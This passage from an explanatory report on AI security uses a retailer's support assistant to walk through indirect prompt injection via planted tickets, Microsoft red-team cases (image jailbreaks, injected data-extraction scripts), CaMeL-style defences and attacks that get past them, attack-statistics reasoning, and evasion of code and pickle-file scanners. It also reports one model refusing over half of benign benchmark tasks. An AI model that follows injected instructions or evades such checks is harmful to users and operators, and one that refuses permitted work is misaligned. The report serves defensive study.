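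The rerun should therefore include both a version of the attack aimed at B's order and an honest claim for a broken kettle. OWASP AI Exchange recommends running the tests at least before deployment and regularly afterwards, reviewing the attacks and detectors each time. In the meantime, the retailer can add an alert for any refund on an order that the customer in the chat didn't mention.

### Microsoft's red team and its 100 products

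Bullwinkel and colleagues describe large-scale red teaming from a developer's perspective. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. These were either standalone models or systems such as copilots (assistants built into other software) and plugins. The early operations focused on application security. Later ones increasingly also tested for harmful content, but the team still looked for stolen data, leaked credentials and ways to run code remotely.

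One of the team's eight lessons is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Researchers often study gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find an input that produces the output the attacker wants. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Microsoft's testers found that simple methods often worked as well and sometimes better, especially when they combined several against a whole system. One operation followed a path that a test of the model alone would mostly have missed. The testers learned which internal functions a product had, used an indirect injection to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

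Another operation tested whether a model that accepts both text and images would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when the request came as text, but often complied when the instructions were in an image. A team that tested only text prompts would have greatly underestimated how often the model would help.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, which runs a model on a fixed set of test questions. A benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined. To explore a newer harm, the team connected a leading model to speech software and built a system that could hold a spoken conversation and try to scam the listener. This proof of concept shows that the components can work together, but it doesn't measure how many people would lose money to such a system.

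Microsoft also concludes that automation helps to cover more risks, that human testers remain crucial, and that harms from content are common but hard to measure. It adds that language models amplify old security risks and add new ones, and that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

Microsoft is describing its own products and chose which cases to include. A successful theft of user data is strong evidence that such an attack was possible, but the number of operations is much weaker evidence about security because it doesn't measure how many flaws the team found or missed. The comparison between simple and gradient-based attacks is informative, but it comes from the testers' experience rather than a controlled experiment. The red team identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams, so readers can't tell from its account how many of the flaws Microsoft fixed. The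 operations ended two years ago, before companies gave agents as much freedom as many now have.

### The dispute over what red teaming is

Microsoft's red team tests for both credential theft and hate speech, but people in the field disagree about whether these belong to one discipline. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, in which a team imitates a realistic attack on an organisation's computer systems. They write that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, so a team that tests only the AI or only the software around it isn't imitating a real attacker properly. They also want AI testers to adopt practices that cybersecurity developed over decades, such as formal rules of engagement and coordinated disclosure of flaws.

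A review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams provides good evidence that the two research communities are separate. All the AI papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers reported no planning before the engagement, no scanning and no analysis of conventional vulnerabilities. The review is weaker evidence about practice, because many commercial teams never publish their work and Microsoft's team was already combining the two kinds of testing.

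Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view. Some people argue that AI is so different from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounty programmes, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems are different in kind, their vulnerabilities aren't. Components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and suitable controls can make a system secure even when its components are not.

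The refund attack supports their reply because it required the index, the model and the tool. Their case is weaker when a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself, because every software component may be working as designed. Their advice to consult psychologists about such harms is sensible, but in giving it they concede that a conventional cyber team lacks some of the expertise needed.

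A report can treat a flaw that nobody can fully repair as a class and list each working attack separately. The software company could then close the refund attack while leaving indirect injection through tickets open as a known weakness. One precedent in cybersecurity is Spectre, a family of processor flaws that the industry contains with safeguards because it can't remove them completely.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues for a broader scope. It traces red teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to later military programmes that trained officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. It argues that AI companies have reduced this exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in finished models. The paper proposes that red teams continue to test models but also examine the people, institutions and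 decisions around a system through seven stages, from inception to retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the retailer, it might ask why software should pay refunds without a person's approval. Requiring that approval could make the ticket attack irrelevant.

One could object that such questions have no detector or success rate, so a company could hold a few meetings and say that it had red-teamed its product. Majumdar and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They want organisations to track, prioritise and repair issues, then verify the repairs, and they warn that red teaming without this follow-up is only a performance. They also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, which brings them closer to Sinha and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. The two papers still differ, mostly on where red teaming ends and ordinary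 management begins.

Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming is a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, summarise their argument as saying that red teaming lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards. Feffer and colleagues want organisations to define their goals, base them on realistic threats, and decide how they will report, disclose and reduce the risks they find. Feffer and one of his co-authors, Hoda Heidari, later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which proposes cybersecurity procedures to remedy several of these faults.

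OWASP's new manual addresses part of the criticism by requiring teams that follow it to set objectives and produce reproducible findings. But a company can still choose only objectives that it doesn't expect the red team to achieve. A reader of a red-team report should therefore check who chose the objectives and whether any result could have delayed the release.

### Who does the testing

Two interview studies give some idea of who carries out these exercises. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused datasets of hostile prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed to take part.

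Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of prompts. They valued a high attack success rate, broad coverage and variety, and some also had to limit the cost of queries. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, using labelled examples of what counts as harmful. Nineteen tested only single messages, although participants said effective red teaming should also cover longer conversations. A retailer that relies on datasets made this way may learn a lot about how the model answers one hostile message but almost nothing about a ticket that takes effect days later.

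The study describes people who make prompt collections better than red teamers in general. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for participants through public datasets and papers, and excluded projects on security exploits and code generation. Someone who attacks a company's refund system under a confidentiality agreement probably would not appear in their sample. The findings still matter to companies that hire such people, because commercial testers may start from the same public collections.

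Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including testers, content moderators and product managers. Of the 15 people in their breakdown by employer, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience in red teaming.

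In the interviews, Ren and colleagues found that organisations marginalised some vulnerable red teamers, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. Teams also lacked methods based on users' needs and behaviour. The researchers attribute these problems partly to resistance and inertia within organisations, and recommend user research and red teaming throughout development. The interviews can show how these problems arise, which technical papers about attacks rarely discuss, but the sample was small and recruited through social networks and personal referrals, so it can't show how common they are, in China or elsewhere.

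Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that companies hesitate to disclose what their red teams find because the results could damage their reputation. Outsiders therefore learn mostly about the exercises that companies choose to describe, including Microsoft's.

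## What the design can guarantee and what repeated trials can show

In the red-team exercise, a planted ticket produced a refund in 9 of 100 conversations. If the software company rewrites the system prompt and the ticket then fails 100 times in a row, the retailer still doesn't know whether the attack can occasionally work. Trials can only put a likely upper limit on how often the attack succeeds, while an argument from the system's design can sometimes show that it is impossible, as long as the design's assumptions hold.

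### Why prompts have no parameterised query

SQL injection works on programs that build a database command by joining fixed text to whatever someone types, such as a customer's name. If the typed text includes the character that marks the end of the name, the database reads the rest as part of the command.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The name can then only fill the placeholder. Even if the name contains a complete command, the database only compares it with the stored names, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee what an attacker will type.

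An LLM has no such placeholder. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. Developers can mark a ticket as data or train the model to give the system prompt priority. Both make injection harder, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about current models, and it doesn't rule out a future model that separates the two.

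David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. In the support assistant, the model can pay refunds and the stranger who files a ticket can't, so the stranger tries to trick the model into paying one. David C therefore emphasizes ordinary code that limits the system's actions more than keeping hostile text out. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Once the assistant has read a stranger's ticket, it should be able to do only what the stranger could do through the contact form.

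### Designs that limit an injected model

Applied strictly, that rule would stop the assistant from paying any refund after reading a ticket. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that aim to keep more of an agent's usefulness. Their shared principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The table applies the six patterns to the support assistant.

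| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any ticket | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate run of the model reads each ticket and answers only yes or no; ordinary code combines the answers | Change the answer for the attacker's own ticket |
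| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the tickets | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

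One of their case studies is a customer service chatbot for a furniture shop, for which they recommend the action selector or context minimisation. They consider the customer's message the main danger because the shop's staff write the documents that the chatbot retrieves. This assumes that the document store excludes product reviews. The support assistant's document store includes strangers' tickets, so its owners would need one of the patterns that isolate retrieved text. The action selector also rejects legitimate requests that aren't on its list, which are common in customer service.

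### CaMeL on the support assistant

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known code-then-execute design. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it extends the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed two years earlier.

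Suppose the retailer has added an e-mail tool and a customer writes, "Please send my kettle receipt to the repair shop you recommend." In simplified form, CaMeL would turn this into a program such as:

```
receipt  = look_up_receipt("kettle")
passages = search_store("kettle repair shop")
address  = ask_reader("Find the shop's e-mail address", passages)
send_email(to=address, body=receipt)
```

1. A privileged model writes the program from the customer's message and the tool descriptions. It has seen no tickets, so no ticket can influence the program.
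2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the receipt and attaches capabilities, which are labels recording where the data came from and who may read it. Only the customer and the retailer may read this receipt.
3. The search returns a help page and a planted ticket, which the interpreter labels as untrusted.
4. A quarantined model reads both passages. The ticket tells it to refund a stranger's order and gives the thief's address as the repair shop's. This model has no tools, so it can't request the refund, and the interpreter accepts nothing from it except an e-mail address. It may well return the thief's.
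5. The address inherits the ticket's label. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the e-mail tool's policy, a short function that the software company wrote. The policy finds a private receipt going to an address from an untrusted source, so it blocks the message or asks the customer to approve the address.

With the dual LLM pattern alone, the thief would have received the receipt, because the plan was correct and only the address was wrong. The permission checks around the tools wouldn't have prevented this either, since the customer is allowed to see and send her own receipt.

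CaMeL therefore gives two kinds of protection. Separating the models fixes which tools the program can call and under what conditions, a property known as control-flow integrity. The labels and policies restrict the data that goes into those calls. Neither protection ensures that the text is true, so a planted ticket could still lead the assistant to give bad repair advice. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final reply, which could repeat an attacker's instruction to a person who then follows it.

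### Assumptions and costs

The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, sound policies and accurate labels. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL also trusts the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools. Trusting the user suits a personal e-mail assistant, whose owner gains nothing by attacking it. It is riskier in a shop, where a customer may try to steal from the shop. CaMeL would protect an honest customer from a planted ticket, but a dishonest one could type a demand for a $900 refund straight to the privileged model, so the refund tool still needs its own limit.

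Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If they are strict, the system often stops to ask for approval, and Willison warns that approval becomes routine.

Most measurements of how much the design reduces task completion use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Tallam and Miller give the original completion rate as 67 per cent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 67 and 71 per cent of runs without policies, and 37.5 per cent with policies for both models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. Both papers promote a competing system, and the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL, so their figures may be somewhat low. But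 poor tuning does not easily explain the drop when Garby and colleagues switched the policies on, because everything else stayed the same. Some tasks require an action that a policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to a file that a stranger could have edited.

CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it without policies on five models, using a different benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so the researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's output. Running two models also costs money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL uses 2.8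 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

### Attacks that get through, and repairs

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system of several agents can be insecure even when each agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. Neither agent changed its plan, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user and sent the e-mail. The researchers' repair makes agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached. In tests with AgentDojo's attacks, the attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with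 CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. The retailer would need something similar if it added a second agent to check claims for fraud.

Garby and colleagues found flaws in the label tracking itself. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and then changes it to "not rich" if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so the interpreter never labels the marker as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance is not low. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that rules out this class of leak. Attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and labels cannot establish whether the contents of such a file are truthful.

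In another of their reruns, with policies off, the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which ones ran. The control flow was fixed, as the design guarantees, but an attacker who controlled the file could still call any tool.

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen faces a similar problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out every branch of the plan in advance, and the agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still steer it into a harmful branch, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes further restrictions on what each branch may do, but does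 not resolve how to detect when a valid request has harmful effects.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each tool call only when it is about to happen. They translate the program into a model of its possible paths and, before anything runs, check those paths against rules that cover the whole sequence of calls. For the support assistant, a rule could require staff approval before any large refund. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair its program.

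### Repeated attempts and clean trials

Most systems in use have no such design, and those that do may contain mistakes, so testers also run trials. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

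1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2 per cent, an attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts. The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt.

If a thief needs only one refund, a test should count the attack as successful when at least one attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If an attack works half the time, ten independent attempts give a success rate of 99.9 per cent by the first count and 0.1 per cent by the second. "Success over ten attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which count it used.

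The same reasoning gives an upper bound on an attack's success rate when it fails in every trial. If the true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For small p, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean trials, the bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A system with a true rate of 1 per cent would pass such a test about one time in twenty, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 conversations per attack, the retailer's penetration test could only bring the bound down to about 6 per cent. To reach 0.1 per cent, the testers would need 3,000 clean trials.

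### When the trials are not independent

Both formulas assume that trials are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the retailer's 300 trials consist of ten planted tickets, each tried in 30 conversations. If the software always picks the model's most probable next token, the 30 repeats may be nearly identical and add almost no information. Even if the repeats vary, they provide little evidence about tickets other than those ten. If each ticket counts as one trial, ten failed attacks are still consistent with up to about a quarter of all such tickets succeeding.

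Garby and colleagues allow for this in their results. In one series, their system resisted all 141 attacks, but these were 47 combinations of task and attack, each run three times. If the 141 trials were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the attack success rate. They count the 47 combinations instead. Using a slightly different method, they claim only that the system resists at least 92.4 per cent of attacks.

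Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, with their repair, no attack succeeded in 949 tasks for each model, and they give an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the success rate. Those 949 cases combine 97 user tasks with only 35 attacker goals, so the bound is a better guide to similar cases than to a new kind of attack.

### Rate per attempt and rate per behaviour

Average success rates hide another kind of dependence. Suppose testers try to elicit 100 forbidden behaviours and, on average, 2 per cent of attempts succeed. The table shows how many behaviours they should expect to elicit at least once, depending on how the successes are spread across the behaviours.

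| Spread of success | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 behaviours succeed 2% of the time | 2 | 18 | 87 |
| 10 succeed 20% of the time, 90 never | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 always succeed, 98 never | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every row has the same rate per attempt, but the rate per behaviour after 100 attempts ranges from 2 to 87 per cent. The formula for repeated attempts is correct for a single behaviour with a known p, but it overstates how many behaviours an attacker will elicit when p is an average over many of them.

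Real models fall between these rows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how the probability of success varies across behaviours with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts rises from n to a larger N, the share of behaviours not yet elicited is multiplied by about (n/N)^α, where a low α means that many behaviours have a success probability near zero. For example, if 60 per cent remain after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 24 per cent remain after 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

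That accuracy may not carry over to other attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some behaviours but rarely or never for many others, a pattern that a single Beta curve can't fit.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on one model, and the one that did worse with a single attempt did better by the fifteenth. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities. Repetition also gives a faulty judge more chances to record a false success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated requests succeeded for 100 per cent of goals according to one check but 50 per cent according to another.

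### Attackers who learn and tests that mislead

The formulas also treat p as fixed. An attacker who sees why a ticket failed can write a better one, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Three hundred trials without a successful attack, using a fixed set of tickets, therefore put no limit on what that attacker will eventually achieve. David C advises defenders to log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their methods and their early failures may reveal them.

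Test attacks may also differ from real ones. In the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL or any other added defence. By the 3/n rule alone, the attacks' success rate would be below about 0.3 per cent. The researchers warn against taking this as general robustness, because AgentDojo's attacks may be too weak and stronger adaptive testing elsewhere has broken every leading model it covered. Another model, Claude Fable 5, refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when no attack had been planted. The researchers suspect that it associates the benchmark with attacks. If so, its behaviour on the benchmark is a poor guide to how it would treat the retailer's customers.

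Testers should therefore divide their effort according to what they are testing. The refund tool's limit is a few lines of code that produce the same result every time, so sending one request just over the limit reveals almost as much as sending 300. Testing a model that reads tickets requires many different attacks, each repeated many times, and some of the attacks should come from people who have seen the earlier ones fail.

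## Experiments on code, dependency and model-file scanners

Much of the support assistant is ordinary code, such as the refund tool and the PDF reader. Scanners can examine that code in seconds without sending a prompt. NIST hopes, in its development profile, that automated tools will do most of the security work. Researchers have tested this by running scanners on programs and model files with known flaws, or by attacking programs that the scanners had passed.

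### How static analysis follows data

Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 static analysers from the research literature and found that 191 of them follow the flow of data. These analysers have a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, such as web forms, and a list of sinks, functions that can do damage, such as database queries. They raise an alert if data can travel from a source to a sink without passing through a check. Simpler tools match patterns and flag every use of a dangerous function, whatever data reaches it.

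Suppose the software company adds a feature that answers questions about returned goods. The model writes a formula, and the program runs it:

```
question = read_message()
formula  = ask_model("Write a formula that answers: " + question)
answer   = run_as_code(formula)
show(answer)
```

Here `read_message` is a source and `run_as_code` is a sink. Whoever writes the question can influence the formula, so an attacker may be able to run their own code. But `ask_model` calls a model, which contains no program text for the analyser to follow. If the analyser treats the model's output as new and harmless, it stops tracking the data at the second line and reports nothing. A pattern matcher would flag the third line, but it would also flag a program that runs only formulas written by its own developers.

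Model output is a new source of input to functions already known to be dangerous. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites several studies of agent frameworks and applications in which text from a model triggered familiar flaws such as database and command injection. A developer can cover this source with a rule that treats model output as untrusted.

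Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sightline* that existing tools either lose track of data that passes through a model or assume that every input affects the output. That assumption misses nothing at that step, but it also marks output as dangerous when the dangerous input did not affect it. In calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs did not affect the output. The assumption was therefore right for most inputs and is a sensible default for a small program. It works less well in a long-running agent, where each model call passes its unnecessary danger labels on to the next.

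Sightline uses a model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, to estimate which inputs influenced the model's output. Xu and colleagues set its threshold so that it would miss about 1 per cent of true flows. At that setting, it removed 44 to 66 per cent of false flows, depending on the model. Sightline works on recorded calls, so someone has to run the program first. The 1 per cent miss rate is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold, and it doesn't cover attackers who write text specifically to make its influence look weak.

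### Flaws that scanners miss in any program

Many of the gaps are unrelated to AI. The analysers in the survey by Hermann and colleagues detect an average of only 2.75 kinds of weakness. Ninety-nine support C or C++ and 86 support Java, but only six support Python, the main language of machine learning. Popular tools such as Bandit and Semgrep do support Python, so the shortage is more serious for researchers than for companies choosing a scanner.

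Only 11.8 per cent of the surveyed papers claim to have found a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. This figure does not measure the share of alerts that are correct. Only one paper measured its tool's performance by exploitability, so the low figure may reflect weak testing as much as weak tools. The survey also found that 147 papers mention no limitations.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested directly whether weaknesses in code could be exploited. They ran Bandit 1.8.4.dev21 and Semgrep 1.155.0 on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. At least one of the tools flagged 701 samples. A language model then read the 654 samples that neither tool flagged and proposed 394 weaknesses in 235 of them. The same model wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs produced evidence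 of a successful attack.

| Result for the 394 proposed weaknesses | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 |
| Partly confirmed | 20 |
| Attack did not work | 208 |
| Could not be judged | 46 |

The 120 confirmed weaknesses were in 83 files, or 12.7 per cent of those that had passed both scanners. The true share could be higher, because nobody attacked the 419 files in which the model proposed no weaknesses. It could also be lower, because the same model proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, and no human analyst checked the verdicts. RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky code, supplied 106 of the 120. In SecurityEval, the only hand-curated dataset of the three, the attacks confirmed 2 of 37 proposed weaknesses.

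The confirmed flaws also differ in importance. Nearly half involved weak random numbers or excessive use of computing resources, which are easy to demonstrate and often do limited harm. Six involved missing authorisation, for which neither scanner had raised an alert on any of the 1,355 samples. The support assistant has this flaw when its refund tool doesn't check whose order it is refunding, even if every line of the tool is harmless.

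*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of a model checking its own proposals by using SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 programming tasks with security tests. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 per cent of the programs that worked but failed those tests. The researchers chose this benchmark because scanners rarely flag anything in it, so the figure is close to a worst case. It still shows that a clean scan can be weak evidence of security when the flaws have no recognisable pattern.

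The same study gave scanner alerts to models while they wrote code. On a benchmark that favours scanners, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security check confirmed a significant gain in only two. A company that feeds alerts back to a coding model and then counts the remaining alerts is mostly measuring how well the model avoids triggering the scanner. Acting on an alert can also break the program. On another benchmark, in 79 of 83 cases, the models removed a network setting that the task required, although their instructions gave priority to the task.

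### Tool servers

An analyser has to recognise where outside data enters a program before it can trace that data. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) explain in *Unsafe by Flow* that this is harder for servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because web frameworks mark these entry points in standard ways and MCP servers don't. Of 100 Python MCP servers they examined, 54 declared their tools directly, 13 routed requests through a general handler, and 32 used a custom or mixed arrangement. An analyser that recognises only direct declarations may find no entry points in many of the others.

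Hostile text can also do harm both in requests to a tool and in the tool's results. A request may carry the text into a command, which general analysers can look for once they find the entry point. They would not normally flag returning a result as dangerous, but a result may carry hostile text back to the model. In one published vulnerability, log text that a server returned could influence a later tool call.

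Hou and colleagues built an analyser with rules for both directions. It found 30 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities, substantially more than the general tools CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk Code. A specialised tool should be expected to outperform general ones on such a test, so its results on unfamiliar code are more informative. Across 15,452 server repositories, it reported possible flaws in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed vulnerable paths in 87 of them. These results are useful, but reviewers had to examine about five flagged servers for each one they confirmed. The tool also does not cover most faults in authorisation and business rules.

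Scanners miss some vulnerabilities because of simple engineering gaps. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a static analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all nine. The detection rates mean little with so few servers, but the cause of the failure is clear and unrelated to AI.

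Other flaws do not appear in the source code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers and argues that reading code cannot reveal how an operator configured a server or whether its access control works in practice. If the retailer gives the refund tool's payment credential more permissions after installation, the code does not change, so the scan result stays the same. Sixty-eight of the vulnerabilities found in the live tests have been given entries in GitHub's advisory database.

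### Dependency scanners and parts without version numbers

A dependency scanner looks up each package's name and version in databases of published vulnerabilities, so it can flag a component only if the component has an identifier and a published vulnerability refers to that identifier. Several parts of the assistant lack one or both.

| Part of the assistant | Usual identifier | What a dependency scanner can report |
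|---|---|---|
| PDF library | Package name and version | Published flaws in that version |
| Agent framework | Package name and version | Published flaws, but not whether the assistant uses the affected feature |
| Fine-tuned model | Private name, perhaps a file hash | Usually nothing, unless someone recorded the base model and published a flaw in it |
| System prompt | None | Nothing |
| Old support conversations | None | Nothing |

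Even a correct match can be hard to interpret. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub advisories for software that uses language models and found that 37 per cent combined several kinds of weakness, including prompt manipulation, poor output handling and the authority to carry out actions. The danger of such a flaw depends on what the model is allowed to do, and a version number doesn't show whether an assistant only displays the model's answer or also issues refunds based on it.

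A scanner that relied on the advisory database also could not have reported the 68 flaws on live tool servers before the database listed them. These limits follow from how the tools work, and they don't show how often a dependency scanner misses a flaw in real AI software.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain that these instructions can import and call almost any Python function. A legitimate file may call a function that arranges numbers into a table of weights, but a malicious one may call a function that runs commands on the computer.

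Safer formats exist, but pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the more popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, and found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of them. Users downloaded repositories with pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month.

Most model-file scanners list the functions that a file would call and compare them with a denylist of forbidden ones. The list is never complete, because Python's libraries contain many functions that themselves call a forbidden function, and an attacker needs only one that the scanner's developers overlooked. An allowlist, which permits only functions known to be safe, flags harmless files because libraries keep adding functions that legitimate models need.

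Hugging Face's scanner uses both lists, and in doubtful cases it shows a warning and lets the user decide. Kellas and colleagues describe a harmless language model with more than a million downloads that carries such a warning. To confirm that it was safe, they had to inspect its operations and read the source code of the library that made it, which few users will do.

### Attacks on model-file scanners

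In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) systematically searched four scanners for gaps and found three classes of gaps. The scanners were PickleScan, ModelScan, and the online services of Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI.

| Class of gap | Cases found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner doesn't follow every route by which a library loads a file | 22 | All four scanners missed 19 |
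| The scanner stops with an error on an unusual file | 9 | 7 got past all four |
| A function missing from the denylist can do the same damage as a forbidden one | 133 | 89 per cent got past the best scanner |

The 89 per cent is a share of the functions that the researchers found while looking for weaknesses. The share of malicious files in circulation that escape detection may be much lower if most attackers use well-known functions. For a determined attacker, though, having so many alternatives matters more than the average. A company can reduce the second gap by treating any scan that ends in an error as a failure.

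NVIDIA, Keras, Protect AI and PickleScan acknowledged the findings, and Protect AI's bounty programme paid the researchers $6,000. There is some evidence that defences have since improved. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that six of eight defences detected a sample of the 2025 attack. One sample can't show that vendors have closed all three gaps, and results for an online scanner can become outdated whenever its operator changes the rules. A quoted detection rate therefore needs the scanner's version and the test date.

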